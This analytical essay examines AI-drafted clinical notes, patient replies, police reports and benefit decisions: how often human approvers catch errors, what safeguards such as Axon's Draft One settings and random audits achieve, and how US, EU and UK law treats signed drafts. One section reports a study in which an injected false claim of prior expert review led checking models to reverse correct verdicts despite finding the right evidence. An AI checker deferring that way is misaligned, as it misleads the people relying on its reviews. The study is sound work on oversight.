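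In New York's logs, staff completed messages 6.76 per cent sooner with the drafts, but took slightly more steps. The faster turnaround helps patients, but it doesn't show that the drafts reduced staff's workload.

The live pilots mostly used GPT-4, and newer models would probably do better. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated drafts for 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. They rated how much editing each draft would need on a four-point scale, but nobody timed the editing. Drafts from Epic, which makes the records software used in most of these pilots, scored 2.38. Drafts from the hospital's own systems, built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 1.46 and 1.41.

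Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 portal conversations. The researchers concluded that editing an AI-drafted reply may take longer than writing one. They inferred this from comparing AI-generated replies with real ones and did not observe anyone editing, so the finding is weaker evidence on time than the San Diego logs.

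### Notes that somebody has to sign

Doctors can ignore a drafted reply with little loss, but they have to produce a clinic note whether or not the draft is any good, which makes notes more like official decisions. Taylor and colleagues studied 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis, who volunteered to let software listen to their appointments and draft the notes. The software drafted 7,545 notes over two months in 2024.

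The doctors changed a median of 9 per cent of the words. Of the 960 notes for which the vendor supplied individual figures, they left 143, or 15 per cent, exactly as the model had written them. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 per cent, although they all used the same software in the same health system. Specialty may explain some of that range, but its size suggests that the share of words changed depends at least as much on the doctor as on the draft.

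The doctors also rated 356 drafts for errors. They reported omissions in 18 per cent and invented information in 11.5 per cent. In 19 drafts (5.3 per cent), they found an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft wrongly recorded that the patient had diabetes, and another included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. At that rate, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts would have contained such an error.

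It is unclear how many of the drafts with errors were edited, because Taylor and colleagues didn't match the ratings to the edits. The study therefore has an error rate and an edit rate but no error detection rate. The doctors could report only the errors they noticed when asked to look, so the true error rate may be higher.

Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking the share of unedited notes to detect changes in doctors' vigilance. That is worth doing, but a rise could equally mean that the vendor had improved its model. Their rating form would be better for agencies to copy. It took a median of 38 seconds to fill in, and a referee who completed one for every twentieth draft would at least leave a record of the errors she saw. Such records are scarce in medicine too. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* reports that little work has compared real drafts with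 doctors' final notes.

### Errors that doctors sent on

In an experiment published in 2025, Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that they asked 20 primary care doctors to review and edit 18 drafts in a simulated inbox. The researchers had planted serious mistakes in four of the drafts. One misspelt the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccines, one overlooked signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

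In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and only one doctor corrected all four. On average, the doctors missed 66.6 per cent of the faulty drafts. This figure is rough because the sample was so small. If 13 of 20 doctors miss an error, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 41 to 85 per cent.

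Between 35 and 45 per cent of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. Two-thirds missed the average error, so many must have edited a faulty draft and left the mistake in. Based on these figures, doctors missed the mistake in between 40 and 50 per cent of the faulty drafts they edited. An agency that treated any edit as evidence of review would have been badly misled.

Afterwards, 90 per cent of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75 per cent thought them safe to use. As far as either account shows, nobody had told the doctors how many errors they had missed, and approvers usually aren't told this about their own work.

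These results seem to conflict with the live pilots, in which staff declined most drafts and rewrote much of what they used. The difference is probably due to the task. Doctors in the pilots could decline a draft they disliked, so some errors must have been discarded with the drafts and never recorded. In the experiment, the researchers asked the doctors to work from the drafts, as officials usually have to do.

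### The cost of starting again

Before AI drafts were available, a doctor in San Diego typically spent about 70 seconds writing a reply, so she can replace a discarded draft in about a minute. In Nevada, reviewing a hearing and writing the decision took three hours on average, so a referee who discards a draft may lose most of a morning, and the agency will then ask why she disagreed with it.

A quota makes this worse. Suppose it takes a referee half an hour to review a draft and three more hours to replace one she rejects. If she rejects a share *r* of her drafts, each appeal takes an average of 0.5 + 3*r* hours. With a 35-hour week and no other duties, she has this much room:

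| Decisions required per week | Hours per decision | Largest share she can reject |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.75 | 42% |
| 30 | 1.17 | 22% |
| 50 | 0.70 | 7% |

If one draft in ten is wrong, a referee with a quota of 50 can't replace all the wrong ones, even if she spots them, without working late, missing the quota or spending less than half an hour on each of the others. Otherwise she has to sign some that she knows are wrong. This calculation overstates the work in cases where she can reverse the outcome by rewriting a page. But managers who base the quota on how long a review takes when the draft needs no changes have limited the override rate, probably without meaning to.

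The 20 per cent use rate at Stanford comes from a setting where people could refuse a draft with little effort, so it isn't good evidence that referees will reject most bad drafts.

### Orders that nobody checked

The errors by Judges Wingate and Neals in 2025 came to light through lawyers' complaints rather than any measurement. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* gives the background to Wingate's order, which paused a Mississippi law against diversity programmes in public schools. In a letter to the federal courts' administrative office, Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant". The court then issued an early draft without the usual reviews and citation checks. He called this "a lapse in human oversight", but didn't say whether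 he had read the order himself.

Neals similarly explained that an intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission and that the draft decision, in a securities lawsuit, "was released in error — human error", according to a Reuters story carried by TribLive. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* reported that the draft attributed quotations to cases that did not contain them. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* lists other faults in the two orders, including misquoted state law and references to people who weren't in the case.

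Wingate replaced his order three days later and removed the original from public view, so that nobody would cite it. This was sensible for litigants, but it makes such errors harder to count. A researcher searching the docket for faulty orders would find this one only as an exhibit to a later motion.

Even an attentive judge could miss an invented quotation, because it looks like a real one. A case from Argentina is stronger evidence that nobody read the text. In June 2025 a judge in the province of Chubut sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for robbery. The defence appealed, partly on the grounds that the police had not properly documented how they obtained footage from neighbours' security cameras. The appeal judges found a sentence in Spanish just above the heading of section IV, the part of the judgment that answered this argument. It means "Here is point IV re-edited, without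 citations and ready to copy and paste".

In *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel, the local criminal appeal court, concluded from this sentence that the judge had used a generative AI assistant. It overturned the conviction and ordered a new trial before a different judge, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The word "re-edited" suggests that the judge had asked for at least one revision, so he may have put some thought into the section. But anyone who read the final version would have deleted that line. According to the appeal court's account of their arguments, neither the defence nor the prosecution had mentioned the line.

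Marval's *Ruling Annulled due to Unverified Citations Using AI* describes another Argentine case, in which an appeal court in Azul annulled a family court's decision about fees. The appeal judges had looked for the legal sources cited in the decision and asked the family court for them, but nobody could find them.

These cases can't show how often officials sign without reading. They came to light because a draft contained a sentence no judge would write or a source somebody tried to look up. If a model leaves out Pell's screenshot and the referee signs without reading the file, nothing in the decision stands out in that way.

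Time records can show some things about a review that the text can't. Cigna's doctors reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on each denial in 2022, or 100 hours for 300,000 denials. That is enough time to read about five words per denial. Cigna disputed that account, but a log with times that short can prove that nobody read a file. Longer times don't prove that somebody read it, because a referee could have Pell's draft open for 20 minutes while talking on the phone.

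## Can officials be made to read what they sign?

A log like Cigna's can reveal that nobody read a file, but only after the decision has gone out. Police departments in the United States can buy software designed to make an officer read a draft before she signs it. The best-known product is Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon, which writes police reports using the audio from an officer's camera. The officer who approves the report usually witnessed at least part of the incident. Her report is often the only official account of it, as Stanley (2024) notes in *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, a white paper from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

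### From the camera to the signature

According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised in May, an officer can request a draft five minutes after she stops recording. She enters the type of incident, the severity of any charge and whether she arrested anybody, and chooses a length between about 200 and 800 words. She can also type or dictate extra details. The model works from a transcript, so the draft leaves out anything she saw but nobody mentioned. Axon therefore advises officers to describe aloud what they see.

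Before she can file the report, she may have to get past several safeguards:

| Safeguard | What the officer must do | What the department can change |
|---|---|---|
| Blanks | Replace or delete each bracketed "INSERT" note | No off switch listed |
| Planted absurdities | Remove sentences such as one about a spy network of trained squirrels | Can switch it on |
| Minimum changes | Change 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the words | Can switch it on, as a block or only a warning |
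| Declaration | Type her name under a statement that she has reviewed the report in detail | Can reword it |
| Blocked incidents | Write reports on felonies and arrests herself | Can switch it off |

Departments often choose the looser settings. Stanley reports that Axon's chief executive said most agencies didn't want the planted absurdities, and that Axon executives said most agencies using the tool at the time used it for all incidents.

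### One false sentence

In an invented case, an officer questions a driver named Cole about a dented car. While she describes the damage, he says "yeah" to show that he is listening. The 300-word AI draft of her report includes the sentence "Cole agreed that he had hit the parked car." The error is material because a prosecutor could read that sentence as a confession. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, raised the possibility of this kind of misreading when it investigated Draft One in July 2025.

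The software adds a blank where the audio lacks a detail that the report needs, such as the colour of the car. The blanks don't help here because the audio seemed to contain an answer.

The planted absurdities don't help either. The officer can spot the squirrels at a glance because they would be out of place in any police report, but the sentence about Cole looks normal. Deleting the squirrels shows that she scanned the page, but she could do that without checking any statement against the recording. Real errors can be just as plausible as the one about Cole. Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion* describes a Draft One report that wrongly placed an officer at a crime scene. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, cited that report in a 2024 memo announcing that they would not accept AI-assisted narratives.

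At 10 per cent, the minimum-change rule requires the officer to change 30 of the 300 words. Axon counts moving words, deleting them and replacing a blank with new text as changes, so she can comply by moving a 30-word sentence to another paragraph, deleting it, or filling three blanks with ten words each. If she instead listens to the recording, finds the false sentence and replaces all nine of its words, she has changed only 3 per cent of the draft. The software would then stop her, even though she did what the rule is meant to encourage.

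A stricter threshold wouldn't solve this. At 40 per cent, the officer would have to change 120 words, most of them probably correct, and could introduce new errors. The rule also conflicts with Axon's advice to add details before generating the draft so that it needs fewer revisions. An officer who follows that advice and gets an accurate draft still has to change 30 words, and the quickest way to do that is to delete accurate text.

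The declaration at least makes it hard for her to blame the software later. But she can copy up to half the draft, 250 characters at a time, before the software asks her to sign. EFF also reported a bug that had let officers bypass the safeguards at least three times.

By signing the declaration, she also confirms that the report is "an accurate representation of my recollection", but reading a draft can alter what she remembers. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later, the participants read an AI-generated report that was either accurate or contained false information. The false reports significantly impaired their memory and influenced how they saw the incident.

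Actively looking for errors and watching the body-camera footage each reduced the harm. The researchers call these safeguards "largely effective" in the paper but only "partial protection" in a conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* An officer who was at the scene may resist a false report better than people who had only read a summary.

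The experiment is a good reason to have officers watch the footage before they sign. Axon's default settings can prevent this. Officers in a newly created user role can read transcripts and generate drafts, but they can't watch the video until an administrator allows it.

### What the police studies found

Axon's publicity quoted an officer who said colleagues testing Draft One spent 82 per cent less time on reports. For *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) tested the tool's effect on speed with 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire. They gave the tool to 42 of them, chosen at random, and timed 755 reports from when an officer opened the form to when she submitted it.

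The trial found no significant time saving. In the main analysis, officers with the tool were about 30 minutes faster on average, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 107 minutes faster to 48 minutes slower. Report times varied enormously, and a few very long ones can distort an average. An analysis on a logarithmic scale, which gives those reports less weight, puts the effect between 20 per cent faster and 20 per cent slower. The trial therefore rules out a saving anywhere close to 82 per cent, but not a modest one.

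One explanation is that the tool drafts only the narrative, while officers also have to enter data about every person and piece of evidence. Many officers already used templates for common incidents. Another explanation is that officers spent the saved time checking the drafts, as a department should want them to. The researchers measured only time, so they can't tell these explanations apart.

The trial found no time saving, but Ian Adams, who led it, said on the Just Science podcast episode *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026) that about half of the officers with the tool believed it had saved them time. Hospital staff had a similar impression of AI-drafted replies to patients.

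Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a three-month trial, EFF reported, because reviewing the drafts took up much of the time they saved and officers had to add what they had seen but not said aloud. Manchester also stopped using the tool in 2024, according to Techdirt, a technology news site.

In England, Hertfordshire Constabulary tried a different tool, which turned video interviews with victims of domestic abuse into witness statements. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* reports that the statements were harder to read than those written by officers, and that the first version of the tool invented some content. In a summary of the research for the ACLU, Adams says the tool added 18.5 minutes per incident. Newer models would probably invent less, but they still couldn't include what the microphone didn't pick up.

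A supervisor normally approves each police report, so police departments already have a second reader. Adams and colleagues tested whether supervisors notice anything different about AI-assisted reports. They gave 80 reports from the Manchester trial, 20 of them drafted with AI, to 92 officers ranked sergeant or above who had approved reports for an average of nearly 22 years. The reviewers identified the AI-assisted reports no better than chance.

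Reviewers gave the two kinds of report similar marks for overall quality but rated the AI-assisted ones lower for accuracy. The estimated drop would move a typical report from the 50th percentile to the 36th. AI-assisted reports scored lower on all six dimensions measured, though the researchers describe only the accuracy result as significant. If the ratings were independent and AI made no difference, the chance of at least one of the six appearing significant would still be about 26 per cent. With only 20 AI-assisted reports, the lower accuracy rating is suggestive rather than firm. It also reflects how accurate the reports seemed to reviewers, not a count of errors against the recordings.

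The approval decisions are more worrying, because reviewers approved AI-assisted reports at the same rate as ordinary ones despite rating them as less complete. The reviewers were strict overall, approving only about 22 per cent of the reports. A department can't rely on its sergeants to catch what a transcript leaves out unless it changes what they check.

### Keeping the first draft

Until recently, police departments using Axon's Draft One couldn't easily measure how much officers changed its drafts. EFF found in 2025 that the system did not keep the original draft after the officer had edited it, pasted it into her report and closed the window. An Axon product manager said this was "by design", to avoid creating "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. The logs recorded that the officer had requested a draft and signed the declaration, but not what she had changed.

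Some departments couldn't find their AI-assisted reports. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not produce a list of them. But the sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, identified more than 3,000 from a few months because each carried a disclosure that staff could search for. Axon now offers a usage report that covers a whole department.

California's SB 524 became law on 10 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB524* (2025). Section 13663 of the California Penal Code requires police agencies to have a policy that AI-assisted reports must name the program, state that AI wrote all or part of the text, and carry the officer's signature. Agencies must keep the first draft for as long as the final report, according to a California Senate press release. The code defines a first draft as the initial text "produced solely by artificial intelligence".

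LCW's *SB 524 Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI Assisted Police Reports*, a law firm's summary, adds that agencies had to adopt their policies by 1 January 2026. The software must also keep a record of who used AI, who made changes and which footage the draft came from. The AI draft does not count as the officer's statement.

Axon announced an option, starting in December 2025, to retain original drafts. It is available only in the United States and is off by default, so a department outside California can still choose to keep no drafts. The system saves the draft from before the officer began editing, but no intermediate versions. A department can also have saved drafts deleted along with the body-camera footage, though Axon warns against that setting where policy requires keeping reports longer than footage.

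Saving even one draft lets software compare it with the signed report and calculate the edit rate. If a reviewer also checks the first draft against the recording, the department can estimate the error detection rate. In Cole's case, the saved draft would show that the confession came from the model and the officer left it in.

Without the intermediate versions, some edits remain ambiguous. An officer may change 3 per cent of a draft, find that the software won't accept it and delete a paragraph to reach 10 per cent, but the two saved texts show only the total change. Across a department's reports, a large number just above the 10 per cent threshold would still suggest that officers were editing to meet the requirement.

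### Checks that reach the file

Other safeguards deal more directly with the approver seeing a finished text before she has formed her own view. The simplest is for Pell's referee to record a provisional decision, with two or three reasons, before she opens the draft. If she later changes her mind, the agency can find out whether the draft corrected or misled her.

This doesn't remove the draft's influence. The dermatology doctors also answered alone first, and they still gave up some correct answers after seeing the model's. But the researchers could measure that harm only because they had recorded the first answers.

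Stanley recommends that police officers give their own account before they see any recording, and suggests that they dictate it and let software tidy it up. On the podcast, Adams similarly advises officers to start with their own notes, let the model put them into shape and then edit every sentence. He expects them to remember less of a report they only reviewed, which matters if they have to testify a year later. Draft One has a box for such notes, but Axon does not store what officers type or dictate there, so the best record of their unaided memory is lost.

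Links from each sentence to its source make checking faster. The officer could click on "Cole agreed" and hear the "yeah" in context within seconds. Draft One displays the transcript beside the draft, but she has to find the passage herself. A link to the audio is better than one to the transcript, which may contain the original mistake. In the Los Angeles study of debt cases, law students whose assistant quoted the relevant lines were faster and more accurate. However, links can't lead to a fact that the draft omits, and a source can make a wrong answer look right, as seems to have happened with some of the dermatology doctors.

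Realistic planted errors could test what the squirrels can't. The software might plant one in a tenth of drafts, for example by changing "He says he texted" to "He says he phoned", then tell the referee if she missed it. Airport security similarly inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. To estimate the share of errors an office catches to within about ten percentage points, the agency needs roughly 100 planted errors, which requires 1,000 drafts. Ten referees who each handle 100 drafts a month would reach that total in a month, but an equally precise estimate for one referee would take ten months.

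A planted error could end up in a real decision. The software could refuse the referee's signature until she removes the error, as Draft One does with the absurd sentences, but it may fail to detect the error if she rewrites the sentence around it. In police reports, a deliberate falsehood would also be easy for defence lawyers to attack. Agencies could avoid both problems by testing approvers on closed cases, but the approvers would then know they were being tested.

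Random audits have no such risk. A second person reads the whole file in a small share of cases, without telling the approver in advance which ones. Suppose a referee signs 100 decisions a month, six of them faulty, and the agency audits five. The audits have a 27 per cent chance of including at least one faulty decision in a given month, and about a 98 per cent chance over a year. That should give her a reason to read every file. In Nevada, random audits would also prevent a referee from avoiding scrutiny by agreeing with the draft.

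Audits are harder for small agencies. About three-quarters of American law enforcement agencies have fewer than 25 officers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*. In a department that small, the auditor would probably be a close colleague of the officers being audited, so neighbouring departments might do better to audit each other.

An agency could instead give the referee two drafts, one granting benefits and one denying them, so that she has to choose between them. This should weaken anchoring on a single proposal, but both drafts will leave out Pell's screenshot if they come from the same summary. This method also doesn't suit police reports, which don't propose an outcome.

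### A second model as checker

A second model is the cheapest check, so agencies will be tempted to rely on it alone. The study of doctors' notes showed that models are poor at noticing omissions. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) found another weakness. The researchers asked four models to judge whether an AI system had completed a task, such as moving 200 rows of data into a new database, and let them inspect the results. The researchers then added one false sentence, claiming that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict.

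That sentence led a model to reverse up to 40 per cent of the verdicts it had got right without it. In most of these reversals, the two Claude models found the right evidence, stated the right conclusion and then gave the wrong verdict. They were also more likely to reverse a correct verdict after a longer investigation. Even a hedged remark from someone who admitted only skimming the work led to the reversal of about one correct verdict in ten.

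These were mostly software and data tasks, but a draft decision contains similarly confident claims. If a checking model reads "The claimant failed to notify his employer" before opening Pell's file, it may find the screenshot and still approve the denial. Telling a model not to defer to earlier reviews helped a good deal. With that instruction, the false sentence overturned 5 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts, down from 18 per cent. But when the model started out wrong, the added sentence sometimes led it to correct itself, and the instruction cut the rate of those corrections from 30 to 12 per cent.

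It is safer to give the checking model the file without the draft, have it list the facts that matter, and only then compare its list with the draft. But even the fact-listing check on doctors' notes missed most omissions, so a referee who sees no warning shouldn't assume the draft is complete.

### What the checking costs

Every check uses some of the time the draft was meant to save. The table compares the 150 minutes the tool might save on an average Nevada appeal with the 23 minutes British asylum caseworkers saved in the summarisation pilot. The staff times are assumptions, except for the length of an audit, which is based on how long the work took without AI.

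| Check | Staff time per case | Share of Nevada saving | Share of asylum saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional decision | 5 minutes | 3% | 22% |
| Following 25 source links, at 20 seconds each | 8 minutes | 6% | 36% |
| One planted error in every ten drafts, at 5 minutes each | Half a minute | Under 1% | 2% |
| Full audit of one case in 20 | 9 minutes in Nevada, 3.6 for asylum | 6% | 16% |
| Reading a second 800-word draft | 3 minutes | 2% | Does not apply |
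| Second model, with staff checking its warnings | 1 minute | 1% | 4% |

Nevada could use all six checks and still keep more than four-fifths of the time saved. The asylum caseworkers would lose about 80 per cent of their saving, even without the second draft, so the Home Office would have to choose among the checks. Auditing one case in 20 would add less than four minutes per case and cover far more summaries than specialists were reported to have checked after the launch.

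The evidence from Manchester suggests that AI drafting doesn't reliably save police departments time that they could spend on these measures. An officer who writes her own notes, listens to the recording and checks each sentence may take longer than one who writes the report unaided. The same is probably true of Nevada's simplest appeals, where the agency could let the referee write the decision herself.

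## When does the law treat the draft as the decision?

An agency can skip all of these checks and still issue a lawful decision, because most legal rules depend on who made the decision rather than on how long that official spent reading. A few rules do depend on what happened before the official signed, and two cases show how far each rule extends.

In the first case, the official handling Anna Boyle's compensation claim reads a model's one-page summary, never opens the file and writes the refusal herself. In the second case, Pell's referee hears him testify, receives a model's draft denial the next day and signs it after five minutes. At 250 words a minute, she could read the 800-word draft and about two of the file's 60 pages in that time. Suppose each case arises under American, European and British law in turn.

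### Who must consider the evidence

In 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture lowered the maximum fees that agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge for buying and selling livestock. The statute required a "full hearing". The agents sued, alleging that when the Secretary signed the order he had not heard or read any of the evidence, or read their briefs, and knew the case only from talking to his staff.

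In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1936), Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear". The order would be invalid if an assistant had considered the evidence and the Secretary of Agriculture had not. The Secretary had signed a statement that he had given "careful consideration" to the whole record, but Hughes refused to treat it as conclusive, because an official could then meet the requirement just by claiming to have met it. That point matters more now that a template can add the same assurance to every letter a model drafts, whether or not anybody opened the file.

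Hughes wrote that an examiner could take the evidence for the Secretary and that "competent subordinates" could sift and analyse it. The court in *Southern Garment Mfrs. Ass'n v. Fleming* later quoted that passage when it considered whether an official could have a subordinate preside at a hearing.

Boyle's official probably broke this rule, because she decided from a summary alone, which is close to what the agents said the Secretary had done. Her agency would reply that the model only sifted the evidence for her. No court seems to have decided whether a model can be a "competent subordinate". The Secretary could ask his examiner what a witness had been like, but a model can't answer that question because it hasn't met any witnesses.

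Pell's referee is much safer under the 1936 rule because she heard the evidence. Her decision, which a machine wrote and she signed in five minutes, looks worse than the one in Boyle's case but is easier to defend. The rule protects claimants best when the official decides from the written record, as Boyle's did.

The stockyard dispute returned to the Supreme Court three more times. In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the Court struck down the order because the Secretary had adopted findings that the department's own prosecutors had prepared, and the agents had no chance to see or contest them. Pell never sees the draft in his case either. But the Court had said in 1936 that an examiner need not prepare a preliminary report and show it to the parties, so secrecy alone is not enough to overturn the decision. Pell would have to show that the draft came from the other side in some sense. He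 would have a decent argument if the agency's fraud investigators had written the prompt.

### How the Morgan rulings protect an unread draft

The last of the four rulings made the first very hard to use. After the Secretary issued a new order, a lower court let the agents question him about how he had studied the record and consulted his staff. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), Justice Frankfurter wrote that the Secretary "should never have been subjected to this examination". He reasoned that nobody may question a judge in that way and that the courts owe officials the same respect.

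Suppose Boyle's lawyer suspects that the official never opened the file. If the lawyer can prove it, she has a winning argument under the 1936 ruling. She may challenge the letter's statement that the official considered all the evidence, but the obvious way to do so is to ask the official what she read, and the 1941 ruling normally forbids that question. The lawyer is left with the letter itself, which a model can make convincing even if the official has read nothing.

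The Supreme Court set out an exception in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971). It said that a court could inquire into an official's mental processes after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour, and could also allow questioning where the official had made no formal findings. AI drafting makes the second ground less useful, because formal findings now take almost no effort to produce.

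The system's log is the more promising evidence. It might show that the official opened Boyle's summary at 10:02, never opened the file and signed at 10:20. A log records what a computer did, so reading it does not require anyone to probe the official's mind. The agency would answer that the 1941 ruling also covered the "extent" of the Secretary's study of the record, and that checking a log is only another way of inquiring into that. The lawyer seems to have the better argument, because the Court was concerned about the cross-examination of decision makers, and a log can be read without questioning the official. But no reported ruling on AI drafts appears to settle the point, and a claimant can't raise it if the agency keeps no log or doesn't reveal that it used a model.

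English law has a similar rule, as the legal opinion discussed below explains. An asylum caseworker must consider all the relevant evidence herself, and having a model process it isn't enough. English courts also expect a department to explain candidly how it made a decision under review. A claimant in London who knew enough to bring a case could therefore learn more than one in Nevada about whether the official had read the file.

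### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. On a literal reading, the rule doesn't apply if a person signs the decision.

European data protection regulators said in guidelines adopted in 2018 that organisations can't avoid Article 22 through token human review, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. An Amsterdam appeal court took the same approach in April 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown that their role was more than symbolic.

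Pell's referee has the authority and the competence. Article 22 sets no minimum time, so whether her five minutes were a token gesture depends on what she did with them. They probably weren't if she compared the draft with her memory of his testimony on the one disputed point, but they probably were if she only corrected a comma and signed.

In December 2023, the EU's highest court established a second way for a draft to count as the decision. A bank had refused a loan to a German woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving a negative report from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained its method in broad terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

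In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the judges held that the score could itself be the decision. They went through Article 22 in three steps:

1. There must be a decision. The judges read this broadly enough to include the result of a calculation.
2. It must rest solely on automated processing. A computer produced the score, so it did.
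3. It must have legal or similarly significant effects. A low score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases, so the score played "a determining role".

The second step matters most for AI drafts, because the judges asked whether a human was involved in producing the score, not in the bank's later decision. On the same reasoning, a draft that largely determined the outcome would count as the decision even if a referee signed it.

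The judges also worried that treating the score as only a "preparatory act" would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain it because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had produced it.

Under the ruling, the model's draft in Pell's appeal could count as the decision, because it proposes an outcome, as a low score in effect does, and the referee adopts it after a short look. But the gap that worried the judges is smaller when the same agency runs the model and signs the letter, because it can explain both. An agency that buys its tool from a contractor and can't see the prompt is in a position closer to the bank's.

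The third step also depends on facts that an agency could dispute. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, notes that the ruling relied on the German court's finding about how often low scores led to refusals. A figure for how often referees follow drafts would be hard to interpret. If nine in ten drafts are right, a referee who checks every draft and reverses every wrong one will still follow 90 per cent of them, while one who checks nothing will follow 100 per cent. A court might describe either rate as "almost all". Pell would do better to show the error detection rate, which is the share of wrong drafts that referees catch.

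The ruling is a poor fit for Boyle's summary, which contains no score or proposed outcome, so there is no way to measure how often the official follows it. Boyle's lawyer would have to argue that the summary determined the refusal by leaving out the colleague's text. The odds calculation for her file shows how that can happen in one case, but it doesn't show that summaries generally determine outcomes, which is the kind of finding the judges relied on. No EU ruling seems to have treated a text summary as a decision.

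If a court treated the draft as an automated decision, a government could still authorise the tool by law. Article 22 of the GDPR allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, based on explicit consent, or authorised by national law with suitable safeguards. Claimants would gain rights, including the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, the EU Court of Justice held that this means an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. For a language model, that explanation would naturally include the prompt and any past cases the search retrieved.

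### The British test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles came into effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards.

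The Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, a test that Article 22 left to guidelines. The person affected by such a decision must be able to learn about it, comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene.

The Act does not define meaningful involvement, beyond requiring organisations to consider how far they relied on profiling. Ministers can define the term further by regulation, and the law firm Kennedys, in *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, advises organisations to watch for new regulations. According to an article on recruitment published by Chambers, a legal directory, the human must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have authority to change it. Pell's referee meets both conditions because of her job. If those conditions were enough, she could sign the draft without reading it and the decision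 would still not count as automated.

*What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the ICO, the data protection regulator, gives two examples relevant to case summaries. The rules on automated decision-making usually don't cover a model's summary of a meeting, because it is unlikely to have a significant effect on anyone. They do cover hospital software that sorts patients by urgency if nobody is meaningfully involved when the hospital acts on the result.

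Boyle's summary looks more like the first example, though it could affect whether somebody gets compensation, which few meetings do. If the model also labelled her claim "low credibility", and the agency used that label to send it to a fast-refusal queue, the label would look like the second example. The guidance warns that organisations can miss an automated decision by misidentifying the step at which it was made. An agency that looks only at the signed refusal might overlook the earlier decision to send the claim to that queue.

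In a draft impact assessment in May, the ICO (2026) cited evidence that organisations are not applying the test consistently. No reported case appears to have decided whether a short review of a model's draft is meaningful under the new wording.

The Act keeps tighter limits on automated decisions that use sensitive information such as religion, political opinion or sexual orientation, which are often the main subject of an asylum interview. If a court found that a caseworker's involvement in an asylum decision was not meaningful, the Home Office could not rely on the more permissive rules and would need a specific legal basis for the decision.

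### Is a summary merely preparatory?

The EU's AI Act regulates systems rather than individual decisions. Its heaviest duties, short of outright bans, apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that qualify, and three of them cover most of the offices described so far:

| Area | Systems the annex covers |
|---|---|
| Benefits | Those that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them |
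| Asylum | Those that assist authorities in examining applications, including whether the evidence is reliable |
| Courts | Those that assist judges in researching and interpreting facts and law, and in applying the law to the facts |

The duties for these systems were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law known as the Omnibus, in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until then, an agency in the EU can run a tool like Nevada's without meeting these duties, though the GDPR still applies.

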